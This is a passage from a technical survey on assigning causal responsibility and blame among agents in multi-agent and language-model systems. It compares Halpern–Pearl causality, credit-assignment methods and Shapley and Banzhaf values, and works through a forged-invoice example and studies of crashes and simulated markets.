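Du and Chen prove that their test agrees with NESS when the model is monotone, which roughly means that each event can only push towards the harm or only away from it. In other models, NESS and the Halpern–Pearl definition can disagree. Suppose the software normally requires one approval but pays every invoice automatically when its approval service is down. The service goes down, the only approver approves a forged invoice anyway, and the software pays it. Changing either the approval or the outage alone wouldn't have stopped the payment, but changing both would have.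 So the approval and the outage form a joint cause under the modified definition, and the approver scores 1/2. Under NESS the approver is not a cause, because the outage was enough to trigger the payment. Beckers uses a case with this structure to separate the two approaches. NESS seems right here, because the software never used the approval. Du and Chen would also clear this approver, since they first check whether an action's effect reached the outcome.

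But NESS can also count an agent's attempt to prevent the harm as a cause of it. Suppose the software pays on the first approval, A refuses at 10:00, and B approves at 10:30. A's refusal left the invoice unpaid, and the software could pay on B's approval only because the invoice was unpaid. Through this chain, the refusal counts as a cause of the payment. Beckers considers such results unacceptable and adds the condition that the opposite action must not have led to the same outcome through all or some of the same events. If A had approved, the money would have gone out through the 10:00 transfer. The refusal's chain also involves that transfer, because the refusal prevented it, so the refusal no longer counts as a cause. It isn't a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition either.

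### How much computation this takes

When testing sets of causes, an investigator can change each event, hold it fixed or let it follow its equation. With n yes-or-no events, this gives 3ⁿ combinations: 243 for five events and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but may need exponentially more time to find one as the model grows. Testing a set of events is somewhat harder, since it also requires showing that no smaller set is enough. Testing is harder still under the earlier versions of the definition.

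Computing the score adds little to this work. Chockler and Halpern report that, for the 2001 definition and yes-or-no variables, the number of NP questions needed to find a degree grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. Each question can test whether k is above or below some value, which halves the remaining range.

Du and Chen search every combination, so they depend on the backward slice to keep the model small. They search the equations first and re-run the system only to confirm the causes they find. This order saves time with language models, because a replay may take minutes and a calculation takes almost no time.

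### Agents that react to one another

In a run with many steps, changing one action also changes what other agents see and do later. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this using a standard model in which agents act repeatedly, each with only a partial view of the situation. Each agent has an information state, which contains whatever it bases its next action on, and a policy that turns this state into an action.

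Triantafyllou and colleagues rewrite this process as a structural causal model by moving all the chance events into background variables. To test an action, they change it, keep every chance event the same and recalculate the rest of the run. The probabilities alone don't determine the result, because models that fit the same probabilities can imply different outcomes for the changed run. They therefore choose a class of models that excludes one kind of implausible answer, and an investigator would have to justify the same choice.

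Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that a definition of causation should have two further properties. The first, counterfactual eligibility, is that an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have been in the same information state in the alternative run. For example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water isn't already poisoned. The assassin uses the first chance, and the victim dies. The victim survives only if an investigator changes the first action and also stops the assassin from using the second chance. The but-for test, applied to sets of actions, therefore makes *not* poisoning the water the second time part of the cause of death. But the assassin held back only because the water was already poisoned, which it would not have been in the alternative run. They therefore treat the second action as a condition of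 the test instead of part of the cause.

The other property, actual cause–witness minimality, extends the Halpern–Pearl requirement of a smallest set to include the events held fixed. In this example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the modified definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause, because with the poison held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim. But the assassin would have switched drinks, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. The new property rules out the combination of the bodyguard's choice and the assassin's fixed action, because changing the assassin's action alone is enough to save the victim. Ranking situations by how normal they are doesn't solve this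 case. The victim survives only if the assassin poisons the protected drink, which is abnormal for this assassin, so under the ranking nobody is a cause.

Triantafyllou and colleagues' own definition has both properties. It starts with a smallest set of actions that would have to change to prevent the outcome, then splits that set. Actions taken in an unchanged information state are the cause, and the rest are conditions.

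### The card game experiment

The researchers used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to see how often the problem cases occur. In each round, a prize card is turned up, all four players play a card at the same time, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. Two agents with fixed rules played against two partly random opponents. For each deck size from four to eight cards, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win and looked for the actions that caused the result.

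In games with six cards, the two agents take 12 actions in total. Judged by counterfactual eligibility, the modified Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly included two or more actions in causes in at least half of these games, and the but-for test wrongly included three or more. The Halpern–Pearl definition also produced at least four causes that violated minimality, in games that mostly had 13 or more causes.

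In the most affected games, correcting these violations changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. These figures are worst cases, not typical errors. The Chockler–Halpern degree was the most sensitive to violations of counterfactual eligibility, but correcting for minimality changed it in only one of the 250 games. An investigator who uses that score should therefore worry mainly about whether the agents would have been in the same information state.

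Another weakness of the standard score is that a more persistent agent can get a lower one. An assassin who would have tried only once to poison the water scores 1, but one who would have poisoned it at the second chance scores 1/2, because the investigator has to block that attempt too. Triantafyllou and colleagues remove this advantage by not counting the agent's own later actions among the conditions, so both assassins score 1.

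Their other change is to average over many causes, which can reverse a ranking. In one five-card game, all four players matched every prize, and the game ended in a 0–0 draw. The researchers found 19 combinations of causes and conditions under which the agents would have won. The first agent could have won the game by playing a different opening card, so its Chockler–Halpern degree is 1. The second agent always needed at least one other change, so its degree is 1/2. But the second agent appears in more of the 19 combinations, and a plain average over them gives about 0.32 for the first agent and 0.61 for the second. The Chockler–Halpern degree depends on the easiest way to avoid the outcome, while the average counts all the ways found. An investigator should decide which matters before seeing the results.

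These experiments had advantages that a real investigation lacks. Triantafyllou and colleagues knew every agent's policy and every chance event, searched all possible alternatives and limited each combination to four actions. For language-model agents, the information state is also hard to define. Changing a single word in a long conversation technically creates a different state, so an investigator would have to decide which differences matter.

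### Disputes over variables and norms

The most serious objection to these scores is that they depend on the choice of variables. Return to the original office, where the software pays at the end of the day. Suppose B's vendor proposes a new variable, S, which is 1 if B was the *only* approver:

S = B AND NOT A

P = R AND (A OR S)

The software pays in the same cases as before. But S was 0 in the actual run, so the investigator can hold it at 0 while supposing that A refuses. The software then doesn't pay, which makes A's approval a cause by itself. B's approval is no longer part of any cause, and B's score drops from 1/2 to 0. Halpern describes the same effect in a forest fire started by both lightning and a match, and considers it a feature. In his view, including such a variable means that the investigator cares whether the fire was due to lightning, and the match had no effect on that.

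This reply makes sense when people build a model to answer their own question, but it is less convincing when they have an interest in the result. The dispute does become more precise, because B's vendor has to defend S openly. That would be hard here, because nothing in the software checks whether B was the only approver. Under first-approval payment, the two transfer variables correspond to separate steps that the software could take. Requiring every variable to match a real step in the system wouldn't settle every dispute, but it would exclude S. Investigators can also calculate the scores with each side's model and report any agent whose position changes.

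The definition also depends on what counts as normal. In a standard example, an assassin decides not to poison a drink, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which has the same form as a payment that needs either of two approvals. A definition that uses only the equations must therefore treat the antidote like B's approval and give the bodyguard 1/2 for saving someone who was in no danger. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) concludes that causation must involve more than equations. The normality ranking used for the 99 doctors helps here too, because a poisoned drink without an antidote is not at least as normal as what happened.

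Halpern acknowledges that this gives the modeller a lot of freedom, because a suitable ranking can clear any cause. He replies that norms have sources outside the model, such as statistics, conventions, moral rules and laws. For example, if a seat belt meets the legal standard but breaks in an extreme crash, people blame the crash, not the belt.

Agents' written instructions could serve as norms, but using them in the causal score mixes involvement with fault. If the forged invoice looked flawless, passing it was normal and marking it as suspect would have been abnormal. The ranking would then give the reader agent a score of 0, although it influenced the payment more than either approver. It seems better to leave normality out of the score, use duties only to decide which missing actions to include, and judge fault separately.

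The formula is also open to dispute. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests 1/2ᵏ as one alternative. That would change the scores but not the ranking, because both formulas fall as k rises. Another alternative, which can change the ranking, is to count how many different changes would make an agent decisive. Suppose one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, both back the winner, and they may split their votes. The second voter scores 1/2 under the standard formula, and would still score 1/2 if they had one vote and the first voter had 1,000. Counting the possible changes gives 3/8 instead, because three of the eight ways to change the first voter's votes make the second voter decisive. Psychologists have found some evidence that people judge responsibility by the number of changes needed, and later evidence that they also consider how many ways there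 are to make an action decisive.

Beckers argues more broadly that definitions in the Halpern–Pearl family are mostly designed to match intuitions about an endless supply of examples and have little systematic motivation. Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to prove a definition right, and aims only to show that his is useful. The disagreement matters to an investigator only in some cases. All the definitions agree that a single but-for cause is a cause, so the reader in the invoice case counts as a cause under any of them. The approvers' scores are easier to challenge, because they depend on how the model represents joint causes, timing and backups.

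## Scoring agents by credit assignment and the Shapley value

The degrees of responsibility in the invoice case add up to 2, so they can't serve as the agents' shares of a loss. Researchers in reinforcement learning developed credit assignment to divide a team's shared reward. Most of its methods compare the team's result with the result under some alternative, and they differ mainly in the alternative used. An investigator can use the same formulas with the harm in place of the reward. A positive score then means the agent increased the harm.

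### Difference rewards

A difference reward compares the team's result with the result it would have had if one agent had taken a default action:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here a is the list of all the agents' actions, a₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's action, cᵢ is agent i's default action, and G is the result. In the invoice office, G is 1 if the invoice is paid and 0 if it is not. Suppose the reader's default is to mark the invoice as suspect and an approver's is to refuse. The reader then scores 1 − 0 = 1, while the clerk and each approver score 1 − 1 = 0. This score is the but-for test written as a subtraction, and it misses the approvers for the same reason. An investigator can compute it from the payment rule or from re-runs, without special log entries.

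The choice of default hardly matters in training, because changing it shifts the scores of all the agent's possible actions by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. But it can determine whether the agent is blamed. If the reader's default were to pass invoices, it would score 0 for passing the forgery and −1 for flagging it, instead of 1 and 0. Passing would still be worse than flagging by 1, so a reader in training would learn the same thing. But an investigator who treated the scores as blame would now clear the reader for passing the forgery, instead of holding it fully responsible.

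### COMA's counterfactual baseline

COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), a training method from 2018, needs no default action. It compares what an agent did with what that agent usually does:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) × Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′))

Q(s, a) is the expected result when the agents take actions a in situation s. The sum runs over every action a′ open to agent i, and πᵢ(a′ | hᵢ) is the probability that the agent would choose a′ after seeing hᵢ. The other agents' actions stay fixed.

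Suppose the reader normally flags 90% of forgeries like this one. With both approvals fixed, Q is 1 if the reader passes the invoice and 0 if the reader flags it.

baseline = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

reader's score = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

Each approver scores 0, because the money goes out whatever that approver does.

As with resampling in a replay, a worse reader would get a lower score for the same mistake. If it flagged only 5% of such forgeries, it would score 0.05. This makes sense in training, because an agent learns most from actions that turn out much better or worse than its average. But if the score is used to measure blame, an agent that is careless all the time gets little blame for each mistake.

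The score also depends on Q, which a neural network called the critic learns to estimate during training. Most invoices are genuine, so a critic that can't recognize the forgery might estimate the expected loss from passing it at only 0.2. The reader's score would then be 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.18. Deployed agents don't use the critic, so an ordinary log contains no COMA scores. To compute them later, an investigator needs the probabilities of the agent's possible actions and either a saved critic or enough re-runs to estimate Q without one.

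### VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition methods learn a separate value for each agent's actions and combine these values into an estimate for the team. VDN (value decomposition networks) adds them:

Q_team = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

QMIX allows any combination in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

Q_team = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ, s), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent

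Both let each agent pick its own best action without consulting the others. Agents use these values to choose actions at run time, so a log can easily include them, and a reader might mistake them for the agents' contributions.

But training constrains only the team's total. In VDN, adding 5 to all of approver A's values and subtracting 5 from all of B's changes neither the total nor any decision. Differences between the values of one agent's own actions are more informative to an investigator, but they still depend on the training data. If A and B always approved or refused together, the data would show only the joint effect of the two approvals. VDN could then fit the data equally well by giving all the credit to A, giving it all to B, or splitting it evenly. In QMIX, the values of different agents need not even be on the same scale.

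VDN also can't represent a rule in which either approver's approval is enough to release a payment. Suppose the reader has passed an invoice and all four combinations of the approvers' decisions are equally common. The best additive fit starts at 0.25 and adds 0.5 for each approval, so it predicts a loss of 0.25 with no approvals and 1.25 with two, when the true losses are 0 and 1. QMIX can represent this rule, since an extra approval never stops a payment.

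### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CASI*, point out that difference rewards and COMA each test an agent's action against only one set of actions by the others. Neither method considers the case where B refuses and A's approval matters, so both miss the approvers.

The Shapley value considers every case. It imagines the agents joining one at a time. An agent that has joined acts as it did in the log, and an agent that hasn't takes its default action. If v(S) is the harm once the agents in S have joined, and n is the number of agents, agent i's score is:

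φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of other agents, including the empty set. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the agents in S join before i. The clerk never changes the result, so it scores 0, and only the six orders of the other three agents need checking.

| Order of joining | Agent that releases the money |
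|---|---|
| Reader, A, B | A |
| Reader, B, A | B |
| A, reader, B | Reader |
| B, reader, A | Reader |
| A, B, reader | Reader |
| B, A, reader | Reader |

The reader is decisive in four of the six orders, so it scores 2/3. Each approver scores 1/6. The orders are used only for averaging and do not represent the order of events in the log.

The Banzhaf value gives every set of other agents the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, instead of averaging over orders. The approvers can act in four combinations, and the reader is decisive in all of them except the one where both refuse, so it scores 3/4. A is decisive only when the reader passes the invoice and B refuses, which is one combination in four, so it scores 1/4. By symmetry B also scores 1/4, and the three scores total 5/4.

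| Score | Reader | A | B | Total | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Would the default action have prevented the loss? |
| COMA | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | How much worse was this than the agent's usual behavior? |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | How close was the action to being decisive? |
| Shapley | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 | What share of the loss belongs to this agent? |
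| Banzhaf | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 | In how many combinations of the others' actions is this one decisive? |

All five scores rank the reader agent first, so the choice of score matters most for the approvers. Someone who has to divide the loss among the agents needs the Shapley value, because it is the only one of the five whose shares always add up to the total loss. The degree of responsibility is easier to defend in a statement about one agent, because it doesn't fall when an investigator adds another necessary safeguard to the model.

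The Shapley value still depends on the default. Suppose the reader's default is to refer the invoice to a human who misses one forgery in five. If the reader does not pass the invoice but someone approves it, the expected loss is 0.2. The reader's Shapley value falls from 0.67 to 0.53, and each approver's rises from 0.17 to 0.23, although no agent's actions have changed.

### Credit in teams of language models

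Developers have begun to train language models with similar formulas, so their training logs may contain a credit score for each agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes SHARP, a method for training a planner and the workers to which it assigns subtasks, and presents SHARP's credit as an approximation of the Shapley value. But a worker's credit is a difference reward, calculated as the success of the run minus its success with that worker's part masked. Two workers that can each make up for the loss of the other would therefore both score 0. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero, so it can't be negative even if the plan is terrible.

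SHARP then adds this credit to a reward for the whole team's success and another for valid tool calls, and rescales the sum using the same agent's results in other attempts at the task. A worker that contributed nothing can therefore get a high score because its team succeeded. Agents trained this way still averaged 32.6 points across four benchmarks, against 30.8 for the best alternative, and the proportion of workers that made the result worse fell from 5.5% to 4.4%.

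Cheng and colleagues measured how rough such credit can be. They trained a language model to rewrite a search query in several ways to find advertisements. Replaying the real ad auction for every combination of rewrites would have been too slow during training, so they estimated each combination's value with a faster evaluator. They later compared the resulting credits with Shapley values from actual auction replays of 1,200 requests, each with five rewrites. For the comparison they used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores have the same proportions.

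| Credit rule | Median similarity to the replayed Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Shapley, with the fast evaluator | 0.42 |
| Each rewrite on its own | 0.39 |
| Banzhaf, with the fast evaluator | 0.38 |
| Leaving out one rewrite at a time | 0.23 |

With a different evaluator, the Shapley credit did no better than scoring each rewrite on its own. The credit was still good enough for training, which raised the value of the advertisements found for new requests from 60.3 to 66.7. In a week-long trial on live traffic, the main measure of value to advertisers was 3.5% higher than in the existing system. But an investigator who used credits this rough to rank five suspected agents could easily blame the wrong one.

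Cheng and colleagues also subtract the average credit in each set from every credit in that set, so that the credits sum to zero. This suits training, which depends only on how the rewrites compare with each other. But in a training log, some rewrites would have negative credits even if all of them had helped.

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose Shapley values for successful runs only. A failed run scores 0, which leaves no reward to divide, so they look for the first error instead. An investigator can avoid this problem by setting v to 1 when the harm occurs. For successful runs, Yang and colleagues also divide each agent's credit among its messages, which a judge labels +1, 0 or −1. A +1 message pushed in the same direction as the agent's overall contribution. If that contribution was harmful, the +1 messages did the damage, though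 someone reading the log could easily assume they were helpful. Yang and colleagues have not yet tested the scheme.

### What a blame score should satisfy

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared five rules for dividing the gap between a team's best and expected performance into blame scores for its agents. For each group of agents, they calculated how much of the gap the group could close by acting as well as possible while the other agents behaved as usual.

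Besides Shapley and Banzhaf, the paper considers marginal contribution, under which each agent's blame is the improvement it could have made alone. This is a difference reward with the agent's best policy as the default. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any group for more than it could have fixed. The paper also proposes a rule of its own, average participation. In the table, "partly" means a rule satisfies a weaker version of the requirement.

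| Requirement | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total blame never exceeds the gap | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total blame equals the gap | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| No group gets more blame than it could have fixed | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Equal contributions get equal blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
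| Agents that contribute nothing get no blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blame depends only on an agent's marginal contributions and never falls as they grow | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Better conduct never increases an agent's blame | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |

Surprisingly, the Shapley value fails the last requirement. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this with a small game in which two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2. The team earns nothing if both choose 0. It earns 2 points if both choose 2, or if one chooses 2 and the other 0. It earns 0.9 points for any other pair of choices.

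Suppose both agents choose 0. Either could have earned the team 2 points by choosing 2, so they share the blame equally, with a score of 1 each. Now suppose the first agent chooses 1 instead. The team earns 0.9, so the gap between what it earned and what it could have earned shrinks from 2 to 1.1. The second agent can no longer improve the result, because every pair that includes a 1 earns 0.9. The first agent therefore takes all the blame, and its score rises from 1 to 1.1 even though its new choice earned the team more.

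The argument applies to the Shapley value and to any other rule that assigns exactly the whole gap, treats equal contributors equally, and assigns nothing to agents that contributed nothing. Designing a score that always rewards better conduct therefore requires giving up one of these three properties.

The Banzhaf value has the opposite problem of assigning too much blame, as its total of 5/4 in the invoice case shows. In a four-agent simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, the Banzhaf total also exceeded the gap when at least two agents had to change their actions together, while marginal contribution assigned no blame.

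For each group, average participation divides the loss that the group could have fixed equally among the members who matter, then averages the results over all groups. Without the clerk, the reader scores 1/3 and each approver scores 4/21, or about 0.19. These scores total 5/7, so part of the loss is not assigned to anyone. Including the clerk slightly lowers everyone else's score even though the clerk still scores 0, which is hard to justify in an investigation.

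The same work also deals with uncertainty about how agents usually behave. Triantafyllou and colleagues require that an agent never get more blame just because the investigator lacks information. They name this principle after the jurist William Blackstone, who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to making one innocent person suffer. To satisfy it, they give each agent the lowest score consistent with the evidence. In their simulations, scores based on the best estimate of the agents' behavior were typically too high. The cautious scores never were, but they fell as the uncertainty grew. Under this principle, the reader's COMA score would be 0.75 if tests showed only that it flags between 75% and 97% of such forgeries.

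### Road crashes

In *Who is Responsible?*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate Shapley values for three simulated crashes based on US road-safety records. At each step of a crash, they let some of the vehicles take the safest available action while the others repeat their original actions. From the next step on, every vehicle drives as safely as possible. They add up the remaining crash risk over all the steps, compute the Shapley values and rescale them to total 1.

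A car that hit a pedestrian scored 1, and the car driving beside it scored 0. A car that left a gas station and merged into a truck also scored 1, and the truck scored 0. In the remaining crash, a car making a U-turn hit an oncoming motorcycle, and each scored 1/2. Either could have prevented the crash by stopping, so the Chockler–Halpern degree would be 1 for both.

The motorcycle's score of 1/2 does not depend on who had the right of way. Triantafyllou and colleagues give an example in which this matters even more. One driver ignores a stop sign and then has no way to avoid a crash. The other drives below the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. The driver who obeyed the law gets more blame under a score based only on outcomes. An investigator can reduce this problem by allowing only lawful actions as alternatives, but must first decide what the law requires.

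Mu and Najib also account for chance. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one of them stops. When braking, car 1 fails to stop 20% of the time and car 2 fails 60% of the time. For each group of cars, Mu and Najib calculate the probability of a crash when that group acts as it did and the other cars do their best to prevent one.

| Cars that don't brake | Probability of a crash |
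|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only car 1 | 0.6 |
| Only car 2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

If neither car brakes, their Shapley values are:

car 1 = ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

car 2 = ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

Car 1 scores higher because its braking was more likely to work. The two scores total 0.88, and the other 0.12 is the risk that would have remained if both cars had braked. Rescaling the scores to total 1, as Niu and colleagues do, would attribute that remaining risk to the drivers instead of the weather.

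These scores evaluate the cars' choices before the outcome is known, which can mislead someone investigating a particular crash. Suppose car 1 braked but slid into the junction anyway, and car 2 never braked. The same formula gives car 1 a score of 0 and car 2 only 0.08, because car 2's choice raised the risk from 0.12 to 0.20. But the investigator knows that car 1 slid, and in that case braking would have stopped car 2 and prevented the crash 40% of the time.

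### Extreme events in simulated societies

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) give every action its own Shapley value. They used language models to simulate an economy and a stock market with ten agents each, and a social network with twenty. They studied runs that ended in an extreme event, such as a jump in market volatility or in the polarization of opinions. To find the risk for a given set of actions, they re-ran the simulation with those actions repeated and all others replaced by safe ones that experts had chosen. An agent's score is the sum of its actions' Shapley values.

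In the simulated economy, most of the risk usually built up well before the event, while in the other two simulations it appeared just before. Tang and colleagues conclude that a few agents typically drive such events. But their measure of concentration ignores the sign of each agent's score, so an agent that strongly reduced the risk counts as much as one that strongly increased it. Summing can also hide an agent's role, because an agent that set off a crisis and later calmed it could score close to zero.

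To test the scores, they replaced the three highest-scoring actions with safe ones and measured how much the risk changed. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, the risk fell by 36%, compared with 5% when AgenTracer's method chose the actions and 1% when a language-model judge chose them. The Shapley scores did best in most comparisons, but not all. In the stock market with a small Llama model, replacing AgenTracer's choices reduced the risk by 45%, while replacing the Shapley choices reduced it by 17%. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, replacing the three actions with the highest Shapley scores increased the risk by 32%. A Shapley value averages over many combinations of actions, so it may not predict what happens when only three of them change.

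The re-runs take fairly little compute because the agents don't make new decisions. For example, an agent that sold its shares in a panic still sells them in a re-run where the panic never happened. Yang and colleagues propose a more realistic procedure that replays the log until the first turn of a removed agent, then has the remaining agents write new messages. This lets them react to the removal, but it requires new language model calls for every combination of agents.

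### Shortcuts and sampling error

Exact Shapley values require the result for every combination of agents or actions. Five agents have 31 non-empty combinations, and twenty have more than a million. The runs of the simulated economy averaged about 340 actions, too many for an exact calculation.

An investigator can run fewer tests by testing only each agent alone and the team with each agent removed in turn. Cheng and colleagues prove that with four or more agents, these results generally don't determine the Shapley values. With four agents, for example, the tests leave out all six possible pairs. If the investigator assumes that a pair doesn't cause the harm and it turns out to, correcting the mistake raises the scores of its two members by 1/12 each and lowers the other two agents' scores by 1/12 each.

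Niu and colleagues shorten the calculation by first checking whether each agent could have reduced the risk by changing one action while the other agents' actions stayed the same. Only agents that could have done so enter the Shapley calculation. In the invoice office, this check would remove both approvers and assign the whole loss to the reader. When scoring an agent, Niu and colleagues also ignore any agent more than k links away. If influence weakens by a factor γ with each link, the error is at most a constant times γᵏ⁺¹. This second shortcut suits vehicles on a road better than an office where everyone reads the same messages.

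Random sampling avoids having to guess which agents matter. The investigator draws a random order, adds the agents one at a time, and records how much each one changes the harm. An agent's estimated score is its average over M such orders. When each agent either triggers the harm or doesn't, the standard error is:

standard error = √(φ × (1 − φ) / M)

For an approver with a true score of 1/6, the 95% interval is about ±0.07 with a sample of 100 orders, ±0.02 with 1,000, and ±0.01 with about 5,300.

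Small samples are unreliable for agents with small scores. With ten sampled orders, there is a 16% chance that approver B is never decisive and scores 0, and a 31% chance that at least one of the two approvers does. The investigator would then report different scores for two agents that did the same thing.

Tang and colleagues checked their sampling on small versions of the economy and stock market simulations, each with 20 actions, for which they could compute the exact values. With ten sampled orders, the average cosine similarity between estimated and exact scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, depending on the model and the simulation. With 1,000, as in their main experiments, it was above 0.99 in every case. But the main experiments involved hundreds of actions, and the similarity can be high even when one agent's score is badly wrong. If ten sampled orders gave scores of 0.7 for the reader,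 0.3 for A and 0 for B, the similarity to the true scores would still be 0.96.

These error figures also assume that the investigator knows the exact harm for each combination. If every combination requires a new run with language models, random variation between runs adds more error. This error averages out over enough orders, but the investigator needs more orders than the formula suggests. An error in the payment rule or a badly chosen default affects every order, so a larger sample won't remove the resulting bias.

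## Turning scores into a ranking and checking it

Replay, Shapley values and the degree of responsibility can all score single actions, but an insurer or a vendor wants to know about agents. An investigator therefore has to combine the scores of each agent's actions, and how the investigator combines them can determine which agent ranks first.

### From actions to agents

Suppose a fraud against the invoice office takes a week. The clerk answers five emails from the fraudster, and each answer reveals a little more about how the office pays its suppliers. The reader checks four documents and wrongly passes one, a forged invoice. Approver A, the only approver on duty that week, approves it. The investigator computes a Shapley value for every action, and the values add up to 1.

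| Agent | Scores of its actions | Sum | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reader | 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Approver A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The clerk comes first by sum, the reader by maximum and the approver by average.

Tang and colleagues sum each agent's scores, which works for Shapley values because the agents' totals still add up to the whole loss. Degrees of responsibility aren't shares of a total, so they shouldn't be summed. For example, an agent that needed three messages to give one fatal order would score 3, because each message would score 1.

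*MAS-Gate* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum of an agent's step scores, so that harmless steps don't lower the score of an agent that took a dangerous one. It rates a step as risky if the step lowers the probability a language model assigns to the correct answer, and as riskier still if later agents use the step's output. This scoring requires knowing the correct answer. A judge then receives the ranking as a hint, together with the whole log. On runs with one planted culprit, the hint raised the accuracy of all five judges tested, by 0.7 to 5.8 percentage points. It helped less when the same suspects were listed in shuffled order.

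But the maximum ranks the clerk last, although the clerk's five small disclosures together did more than anything the other agents did. The average has a worse flaw for this purpose, because an agent can lower its score by doing harmless work. If the reader had checked four more genuine documents, its average would have halved.

A score also shouldn't depend on how an agent divides its work into messages. In the original invoice case, the Shapley values were 2/3 for the reader and 1/6 for each approver. Suppose approver A has to send two messages, "approve" and "confirm", before its approval counts. Each message then scores 1/12, so A's total is still 1/6, but B's score rises to 1/4 and the reader's falls to 7/12. The two approvers now have different scores even though they made the same decision.

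Du and Chen avoid this by giving each agent the highest degree of responsibility it has in any cause. Removing either of A's messages cancels A's approval, so no smallest cause contains both, and A and B stay at 1/2 each. They prove that this holds whenever every event can only push towards the harm. An investigator who prefers Shapley values can get similar protection by treating each agent as a single player and replacing all its actions at once. In the week-long fraud, this would also show the combined effect of the clerk's answers.

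### Ties, intervals and rankings to withhold

*SIRCA* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, breaks ties between steps by comparing their role in the failure, then their relevance to the complaint, then an unadjusted version of the score. If the steps are still tied, it ranks the earlier one first. This does no harm if a developer is going to look at every step anyway. But in a report about the forged invoice, it could rank approver A above approver B only because A approved a few minutes sooner, so the report should give them the same rank.

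Agents whose estimated scores differ slightly may also have equal true scores. With 100 sampled orders, the 95% interval for the difference between two approvers with true Shapley values of 1/6 is about ±0.11. This is wider than the ±0.07 for either score alone because at most one of the approvers is decisive in any order, so a high estimate for one tends to go with a low one for the other. Estimates of 0.21 for A and 0.13 for B would therefore give no reason to rank A above B.

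A score from an exact formula still needs an interval if the formula's inputs vary. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had a language model mark the work of groups of agents against a list of criteria, three times each, with randomness turned off. The three results differed on 5.3% of the criteria for the full team. For 22.3% of the criteria, they differed for at least one smaller group. These differences all affect the Shapley value, because it uses every group.

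The interval in Du and Chen's system instead covers every score that is possible given what the missing log entries might have contained. Re-running the system more often won't narrow it.

Intervals can also apply to the position of the error in the log. In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) return a set of steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability. They score the decisive error in each of a sample of past failures, where a lower score makes a step easier to keep in the set, and use these scores to set a cut-off for new cases. With 99 past failures and a target probability of 80%, the cut-off is the 80th lowest score. The guarantee holds on average over many cases, if the new failure resembles the past ones and has a single decisive error.

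With a target of 80% on Who&When, Feng and colleagues could rule out only 12–31% of a typical log, depending on the method. Removing steps from the end worked best because the decisive errors in that benchmark tend to come early. They scored the steps with GPT-4o mini, and a stronger model would probably rule out more. Still, a set that covers most of the log usually includes most of the agents, so it is not a sound basis for ranking them.

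For some harms, no agent ranks above the others. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, and concludes that only the agents as a group can be held responsible for it. Suppose five agents each round a delivery estimate up a little, and any three of these changes would have been enough to lose the customer. Each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, so the correct ranking is a five-way tie, even if a manager wants a single name.

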